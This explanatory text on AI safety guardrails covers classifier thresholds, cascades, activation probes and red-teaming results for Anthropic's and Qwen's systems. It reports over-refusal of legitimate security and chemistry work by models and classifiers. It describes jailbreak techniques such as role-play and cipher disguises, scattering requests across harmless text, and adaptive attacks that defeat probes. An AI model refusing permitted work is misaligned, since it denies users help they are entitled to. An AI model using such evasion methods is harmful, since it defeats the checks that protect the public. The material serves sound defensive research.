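To train a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which can stop a reply early, Zhao and colleagues tried to find the exact token at which each harmful reply in the training data became harmful. They cut the reply off at successive points and had several models continue it. A point counted as harmful if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model, judging only the text so far, agreed that it was already unsafe. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that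 human annotators had chosen. Its F1 scores were only around two points lower than those of the version that reads complete replies.

### What the tests of Constitutional Classifiers found

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recruited red-teamers through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

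None of the 113 reports that participants submitted achieved this for all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grading instead of the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned points without giving much practical help.

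However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. That rate is too high for a general assistant, and a filter that blocks nearly half of all requests will stop many attacks along with the harmless requests. The result shows that classifiers can withstand sustained human attack when they are allowed to block many harmless requests, but it doesn't show how well a usable version would do.

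The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the software had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Developers therefore need to test the complete system, because a correct flag can't keep harmful text from users if the software acts on it too late.

For the revised version, the team added many more allowed categories, reset the thresholds, used more variations and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team started from a copy without safety training because a model that has already learned to avoid all talk of explosives, for instance, has trouble learning a narrower rule. This version covered only chemical weapons.

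Anthropic's summary of its work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, and Anthropic designed its 2026 successor system to reduce this increase. Most of the text the classifiers processed was input, since the average conversation contained about 19,000 tokens of input and 600 of reply.

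Comparing 0.38% with the prototype's 44% overstates the improvement, because the prototype covered more kinds of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%, still far below 44%. The newer classifiers also stopped more attacks than the prototype on prompts sampled from the earlier red-teaming, though nobody had designed those prompts to defeat the newer classifiers.

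Wrongful refusals also affect chemists more than the average user. On harmless chemistry questions from ordinary users, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem seems to be that a small model can't understand advanced chemistry well enough to recognise it as harmless.

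Stopping replies partway through usually kept harmful information from users. Sharma and colleagues examined what a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped each reply, and found harmful information in 117 of 10,000 automated attempts. Determined people are a stronger test than automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Over seven days, 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got the system to answer all eight. The classifiers made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but one of these four found one.

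The paper also compares its trained classifiers with three made by giving instructions to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which also received 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, caused a smaller rise in refusals and cost less to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not trained specifically to apply policies, as gpt-oss-safeguard is, so the gap may be smaller today. Training a dedicated classifier still seems worthwhile for a rule like Rule 1, which is severe and seldom changes. A model that reads the policy makes more sense for rules that change every few weeks or apply to few exchanges.

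### Errors in the training labels

A classifier learns from its labels, including the wrong ones. In a set of 1.19 million labels, a 2% error rate would mean nearly 24,000 mistakes. Random mistakes mainly blur the boundary between harmful and harmless content, but consistent mistakes do more damage because they teach the classifier a false rule. For example, if reviewers always marked questions about pesticides as harmful, the classifier would learn to block gardeners' ordinary questions about them.

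Synthetic data can be mislabeled, because each example's label comes from its category in the constitution, and the model writing the example may not produce what the category describes. If the model refuses to write a harmful reply and its refusal is labeled harmful, the classifier learns that refusals are harmful. Sharma and colleagues also warn that weak attack examples can make a classifier worse. They left automatically generated attacks out of the revised version because the accompanying examples, which were supposed to be harmless, were too close to the forbidden categories.

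Zhao and colleagues had several Qwen models vote on each label, and the winning labels had F1 scores above 90 when compared with human labels. They then split the data again, trained models on one half and used them to correct the labels in the other. This raised average F1 scores by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, a small gain for a complete second pass over the data. All the models they name for this work belong to the same family, so they may make the same mistakes, which voting cannot reveal. The mail assistant's developer should have people check a random sample of the labels, paying most attention to cases near the limits of Rule 1.

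### Uneven performance across languages

A guard that works well in English can fail in a language its developer never tested. When Zhao and colleagues ran several guards on harmful prompts in many languages, Nemotron Safety Guard V2 had an F1 score of 95.4 in English but 21.1 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, was much more consistent, scoring 92.1 in English, 88.4 in Arabic and an average of 83.9 across 30 less common languages.

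In loose mode, however, Qwen3Guard's score fell to 74.8 in English and 43.9 in those 30 languages. It must therefore have labelled much of the harmful text in the less common languages "controversial", which loose mode allows. A developer who tested only in English might accept the lower score without realising how much protection users of other languages would lose.

The amount of training data in each language explains part of this pattern. Chinese and English make up nearly half of Qwen3Guard's examples, while Arabic makes up less than 5%. Other factors matter too, because Indonesian has a larger share than Arabic but a lower score. The gap also depends on the task. On a separate test of replies instead of prompts, Nemotron Safety Guard scored 76.9 in English and 63.6 in Arabic.

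Dialects are also hard to cover with translated data. The Qwen team translated its data into 15 more languages by machine, which usually produces the standard written form of a language, but people who write to a chatbot in Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic may use quite different words. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, separates its results by dialect because a single figure for "Arabic" could hide a dialect in which a guard hardly works. Any developer with many users in a region with its own dialect would need examples written by local speakers.

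### Learning the disguise instead of the request

Developers often add known jailbreaks to the training data. If every role-play in the data hides a harmful request and every harmless example is a plain question, the classifier can reduce its errors by treating role-play as a sign of harm. It will score well on a test with the same kinds of attack, but it will block people writing a play and may miss harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training data.

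To keep a classifier from treating a prompt's disguise as a sign of harm, *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same disguises to harmless prompts as to harmful ones, so that only the underlying request separates the two groups. The Qwen team did something similar with ordinary wording by pairing dangerous questions with safe ones that have the same sentence structure.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the training worked against new disguises by using 5,681 attack prompts with techniques absent from the training variations. The revised system blocked more than 95% of them. The output classifier did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, probably because it reads only the reply, which often contains recognisable weapons information however the question is disguised. Some of the new disguises also made the main model write worse answers, which may have looked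 more suspicious.

An attacker can also disguise the model's answer by getting it to write in a cipher. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message says, because the output classifier may be unable to read the reply. They therefore also flag harmless requests, such as a parent asking for help with coded clues for a treasure hunt.

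## Setting the threshold and deciding what a flag does

A trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold, the score above which the software flags the exchange. The developer also decides what the software does after a flag, such as refusing the request, passing it to another model or only recording it. These choices depend on each other, because a developer can tolerate more false flags when each one inconveniences the user only slightly.

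### What moving the threshold changes

Suppose that in 100 of the mail assistant's million daily exchanges, someone asks for weapons details that Rule 1 forbids. The table gives invented results for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 5,000 |

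Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, and the number of false flags for each additional harmful exchange caught rises as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more harmful exchanges and adds 400 false flags, or 16 for each one caught. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 catches only four more and adds 4,500 false flags, or 1,125 for each one caught. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful exchange than to block a harmless one.

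### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a harmful exchange through, and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the software lets the exchange through, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. If it blocks the exchange, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

> *p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_block

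Adding *p* × C_block to both sides and dividing by the total cost gives the rule:

> flag when *p* > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the developer should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the developer should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. In the table, four (0.09%) of the 4,504 exchanges that score between 0.1 and 0.5 are harmful. Flagging them makes sense only if a miss is more than 1,125 times as bad as a false block.

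Estimating the costs is harder than applying the formula. For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each type of request on five properties. Two concern potential harm, namely how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how dangerous that attack would be. Two others are the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth, technical complexity, affects both the potential harm and the benefit.

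### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs probabilities, but a classifier's raw scores often aren't probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of harm, so that about 10% of the exchanges that score 0.1 are harmful. The scores in the table are far from calibrated, since fewer than one in a thousand exchanges that score between 0.1 and 0.5 are harmful.

Training data can cause this problem. If half the training examples are harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a similar example is harmful. In the assistant's traffic, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, again about 0.09%. To correct the scores, the developer can have people label samples of real traffic from each range of scores and use the share labeled harmful in that range as *p*.

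Attackers can undo this correction by rewording a harmful request until it scores low, which raises the share of harmful exchanges in a range of scores the developer had measured as safe. The rule also treats each exchange separately, but an attacker can try hundreds of times and may need only one success.

The two harms also have to be measured on the same scale, which is difficult when one is a wasted minute and the other is thousands of deaths. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the rule sets the limit at about one chance in a million. The assistant's average exchange has one chance in 10,000 of being harmful, so the software would block everything that the classifier could not clear with near certainty. Nobody could label enough traffic to check such small probabilities, and if the estimated harm were wrong by a factor of 100, the limit would be wrong by almost the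 same factor.

For catastrophic harms, the formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold than for choosing its exact value. A developer might instead decide how many false blocks users can tolerate, set the threshold accordingly and use other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags on the mail assistant. The next table compares two classifiers that each catch 95 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges.

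| False block rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | About 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | About 3,800 | About 2.4% |

The higher rate is the rise in refusals in Anthropic's 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers, and the lower rate comes from Anthropic's 2026 successor system. The table applies each rate to the assistant's 999,900 harmless exchanges a day.

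Raising the second classifier's threshold would reduce its false flags, but the classifier would probably also miss more harmful exchanges. To match the first classifier, it has to get better at distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones, which usually takes better training data or a larger model.

A guardrail can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Blocking 40 harmless requests to stop one harmful one is worthwhile if the harm is serious enough. But a high share of wrong flags should limit what the developer does to a flagged user. Suspending an account after a single flag would be unreasonable if 97 of every 100 flagged users had done nothing wrong.

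### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

A developer who is especially worried about missing harmful requests can deliberately flag requests that are probably harmless as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these extra requests as a safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because one that barely gets a request past the classifier may unlock only the probably harmless requests in the margin rather than dangerous ones.

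In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
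| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing security updates | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5's other abilities without waiting for more precise classifiers. In biology it went further and blocked almost all requests at launch. It had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not get elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months.

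At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal. That figure includes correct flags, and because it is an average across all users, the rate for a particular group, such as security workers, could easily be much higher. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai takes the figure for a 5% false positive rate, then says that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in his company's tests.

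The flags also affected harmless requests, so people with questions about symptoms or laboratory results got answers from a weaker model. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, Anthropic had added a classifier that wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

Safeguards can also lower test scores. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. The two models have identical weights, but when Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened, the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task. The gap of about five points is a rough measure of how much Fable's stricter safeguards lowered its score.

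Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In its own tests, this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, it reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities.

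*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as strong as before. All these figures are the company's own, and a fall in blocked requests can't show whether the classifiers also miss more harmful ones.

### What a flag can do

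Refusing the request is only one possible response.

| Response | Effect on a wrongly flagged user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer | Withholds the harmless parts of an answer too |
| Partial answer | Gets the principle without the details | The model may misjudge which details are dangerous |
| Rerouting | Gets an answer from a less capable model | Works only if that model lacks the dangerous ability |
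| Identity check | Waits for approval, then gets fuller help | Excludes people who cannot prove their role |
| Human review | Waits for a reviewer's decision | Is slow and expensive, and exposes private text |
| Logging only | Notices nothing | Does not prevent the harm |

Rerouting a harmless request does less damage than refusing it, so rerouting justifies a lower threshold. Suppose that refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of damage, rerouting it does 0.1 and missing a harmful request does 99. The cost rule then sets the threshold at a 1% chance of harm for refusing and about 0.1% for rerouting, provided that rerouting prevents the harm equally well. A developer can also combine responses by logging requests with low scores, rerouting those with medium scores and refusing only those with the highest.

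Fable 5.1 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Users see a notice, and if they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect frequent switches even during routine security work. The classifiers that flag requests also read files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the classifier again.

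To make coordinated attacks more expensive, Anthropic charges for certain requests, including biology requests, that it blocks before the model has written anything. It says it applies the charge where its false positive rates are lowest, but a biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier still pays for that request.

Rerouting isn't suitable for every kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

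Partial answers work best when users know they are partial. Fable 5's hidden safeguard weakened its help with building advanced AI without users knowing. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and produce few false positives. That is an advantage, but a user who doesn't know about the safeguard may rely on a bad answer and has no reason to report a mistake.

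Identity checks add evidence that isn't in the text of a request. In the cost rule, they lower *p* for an approved user. When Anthropic described its vetting in May 2025, its staff examined each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Information security matters because an attacker could use a stolen account. Anthropic now runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI has a similar one called Trusted Access for Cyber.

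Human review is practical only when flags are few. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the better classifier's 595 daily flags take about 30 hours to review, a day's work for about four people. The other classifier's 3,895 flags would need about 24 people. Most users of a chat service won't wait for a reviewer, so review is better suited to actions that can be delayed, such as a large payment.

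Logging is the safest way to try out a new classifier, because its mistakes affect nobody while the developer measures them.

### The case for and against strict settings

Over-refusal is the refusal of legitimate requests, whether caused by a classifier or by the model's own training. Anthropic's 2025 tests showed how often it affects advanced chemistry questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how it affects security workers, using 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models tested refused 12.2% overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

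Refusals were most common in some of the most important work. The models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none of the requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not mention it (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. When they removed the claims from refused requests, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

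The study's percentages also don't carry over to Fable 5's classifiers, because all three models date from 2024 and the refusals came from the models' own training. The researchers counted vague, generic advice as refusal, too. Still, recent complaints follow the same pattern. Khera said that ordinary terms from vulnerability work often triggered Fable 5's safeguards, and a researcher quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) said that even asking for a code review triggered them. These are anecdotes, and many of the people who commented publicly work for companies that sell security products.

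The best argument for starting strict is that a developer can reverse a false block later but can't take back dangerous help. Matt Suiche of Tolmo, an AI security company, similarly said of Fable 5 that it was better to catch too many people at launch and relax the limits over time. Strict settings can also let a company release a model to everyone else sooner.

Critics reply that the restrictions mainly affect defenders. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders who work within an organisation's rules often can't. An automated defender is even worse off, because it may be unable to rephrase a refused request and could leave a system exposed. Strictness can also drive users away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions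 (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The critics' argument is strongest when attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that any free model would also find stops few attackers and hinders many defenders, but a block may prevent a real attack if no other model can find the flaw. Anthropic uses roughly this distinction for vulnerability searches, and it implies that a strict setting should be temporary. As other models gain the same abilities, each missed attack adds less harm, so the threshold should rise under the cost rule.

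Developers have less room to raise the threshold in biology, because a threshold high enough for vaccine and drug researchers would also help someone who wants a weapon. Verified access is probably better for professional work, although it arrives slowly. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and Fable 5.1 still sent life-science research requests to weaker models. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life scientists to apply for verification, but access still went to vetted organisations, which leaves out researchers who work alone.

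## Combining classifiers to cut cost and close gaps

Moving the threshold only trades missed harm against false blocks, but adding a second classifier can reduce both. It can also save money if a cheap classifier handles most of the traffic and an expensive one handles the rest.

### When two checks are better than one

Suppose the mail assistant has two checks for weapons details, and the software blocks an exchange if either check flags it. Each check misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Of the day's 100 harmful exchanges, one gets through instead of the ten that would get past a single check.

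Errors are seldom independent, because some harmful exchanges are hard for any classifier to recognise. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that allows for this. If the two miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

> joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two checks each have a miss rate of 10%, both miss 1% of cases when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. The second check catches about half of the first check's misses when ρ is 0.5, compared with nine-tenths when ρ is 0.

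Two guard models probably share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Using models from different companies helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software that AI models write and test, cites an experiment in which combining different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. One reason the paper gives is that companies train on overlapping public text. Neither paper tested guardrails, but guard models start as general language models, so the same problem seems likely.

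Attackers can make two checks fail together even if the checks make unrelated mistakes on ordinary traffic. They can keep changing a request until it passes both, then reuse the method. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* warns that a single prompt injection could get past both the main model and a guardrail built from a language model. It suggests adding rules or traditional machine-learning classifiers, which work differently.

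Safeguards with different designs don't always work better together, though. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked them with a program that adapted its prompts to each safeguard. The strongest safeguard, a guard model, let 3% of attacks succeed when used alone. All seven together let 2% succeed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other six together let 57% succeed, more than the 47% predicted from separate tests of each safeguard. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

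The extra safeguards added little because several blocked almost no attack prompts, but they still caused false refusals. The system refused 26 of 100 harmless prompts with only the guard model in place and 83 with all seven safeguards, including 23 that it had answered when each safeguard was used alone. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, and these changes interacted.

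The exact percentages won't apply to a current commercial system, because the models were small and old and the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. But the test shows why a developer should attack the assembled system instead of estimating its miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its parts.

The rule for combining two checks also matters. For the next table, we assume that each check misses 10% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

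| Rule | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either check flags | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both checks flag | 19% | 0.01% |

Developers can block content only when both checks flag it, which suits them if their main problem is false blocks, or when either check does, if they mainly fear misses. The software can also average the two scores, so strong evidence from one check outweighs slight doubt from the other.

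### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's text and the model's reply separately, so they could miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. For example, the reply "Yes, twice that amount will work" is harmless if the question was about sugar in a cake, but could be dangerous if it was about a toxin.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered parts of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier didn't flag it. In the other, the attacker got the model to answer in coded or figurative language that looked harmless when read without the question.

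These disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first assesses the user's text, as an input classifier would, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens while the main model writes it. A scattered request often becomes recognisable at this point, because the model has to put the parts together to answer. To limit computation, the software stores the processed conversation so the classifier doesn't have to reread everything for each batch. The classifier needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier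 also worked well as an exchange classifier.

The team then had red-teamers try to get both designs to answer eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and two in about 226,000 queries to the one with the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

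The new design cost about 50% more to run. The old output classifier was a small model, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 to read both questions and replies.

### Screening everything with a small classifier

Most exchanges are obviously harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes money. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic to it.

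If running the larger classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

> 1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. For the mail assistant, the small classifier would read all one million daily exchanges, and the larger one would read 100,000 of them.

The small classifier is the cheaper of the two to run but accounts for about 77% of the total cost (0.33 out of 0.43 units per exchange), so further savings have to come mainly from making it cheaper. Halving its cost would save about 0.17 units per exchange, while halving the share of traffic it passes on would save only 0.05.

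The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag only triggers a check by the larger classifier. Its misses are more serious, because the larger classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the small one passes as safe. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming.

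Suppose the small classifier catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger one would catch 95%. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches about 93%. If the larger one would also miss everything the small one misses, the cascade catches 95%. Shared misses therefore do no harm in this design, but they remove most of the benefit of a second check when either check can block an exchange alone.

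In Anthropic's test, the complete cascade cost 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from an updated version of the larger classifier and software improvements, which together cut the cost about threefold. The screening step accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the cost calculation above, which uses rounded figures.

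Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Probes on the main model's activations

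Anthropic further reduced the computation needed for screening by replacing the small classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes each token, and they represent the text so far. The main model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no extra computation.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a learned constant, then:

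> raw score *z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*
>
> estimated probability of harm = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*ₜ))

A raw score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. Anthropic's probe used activations from every layer of the model because using fewer layers gave worse results.

#### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single word can produce a misleadingly high score. During training, the team therefore averaged the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

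> z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. That one token has an estimated probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is about −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. The evidence of harm has to continue over several tokens to raise the average above zero. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, the software keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

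#### Weighting the training loss

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must judge a reply before it is complete. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, with only one going on to discuss making a weapon. The shared opening would then appear in the training data once labelled "harmless" and once labelled "harmful". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

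Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm:

> weight at *t* = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of exp(z̄ₛ/τ) over all positions *s*)
>
> loss = the sum over *t* of weight at *t* × BCE(*y*, estimated probability at *t*)

As before, *y* is the label for the whole exchange and BCE is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how much extra weight the loss gives to high scores. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax.

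If an exchange had only two positions, with average scores of −3 and 3, the weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. So in a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty, if it scores the later harm highly. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a large penalty. This matches live use, where a single flag can stop the reply. On a fixed set of past attacks, this loss worked better than the blend of current and highest scores that Anthropic had used to train its 2025 output classifier.

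#### What a probe costs and how well it works

The paper estimates how much computation each method takes, using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all layers of the version with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The team compared its probe with the cascade's two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier and slightly more than the larger one. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

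Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two ordinary classifiers, whose errors were more strongly correlated. The probe was trained on much the same data as the classifiers, so the difference probably comes from its use of the main model's activations instead of the text. The team chose the weight of each score using the same attacks it tested on, which could make the results look better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

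Probes can still fail completely against an attacker who knows how they respond. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but none of those from a program that checked each attempt against the probe and kept only the ones that passed. Users of a commercial service don't normally get such direct feedback, but they can often learn something from which requests it refuses.

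Only an organisation that runs the main model can add a probe, because most companies that rent access to a model never receive its activations. The organisation also has to retrain the probe whenever the main model changes.

### Four generations of Anthropic's system

Anthropic's final design uses a probe to monitor every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the software also runs a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the raw scores:

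> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.75. The classifier alone would have labeled the exchange harmless, but the probe's larger score outweighs it. In the earlier cascade, the final decision depended only on the larger classifier.

Anthropic tested this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the total is about 0.055 units per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43.

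The paper compares all four designs. Costs are relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
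| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A system that costs 3.5 instead of 100 could let a developer cover several more kinds of harm for the same money. The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cost reduction, uses the exchange classifier as its baseline. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, and some of it comes from newer models and better software.

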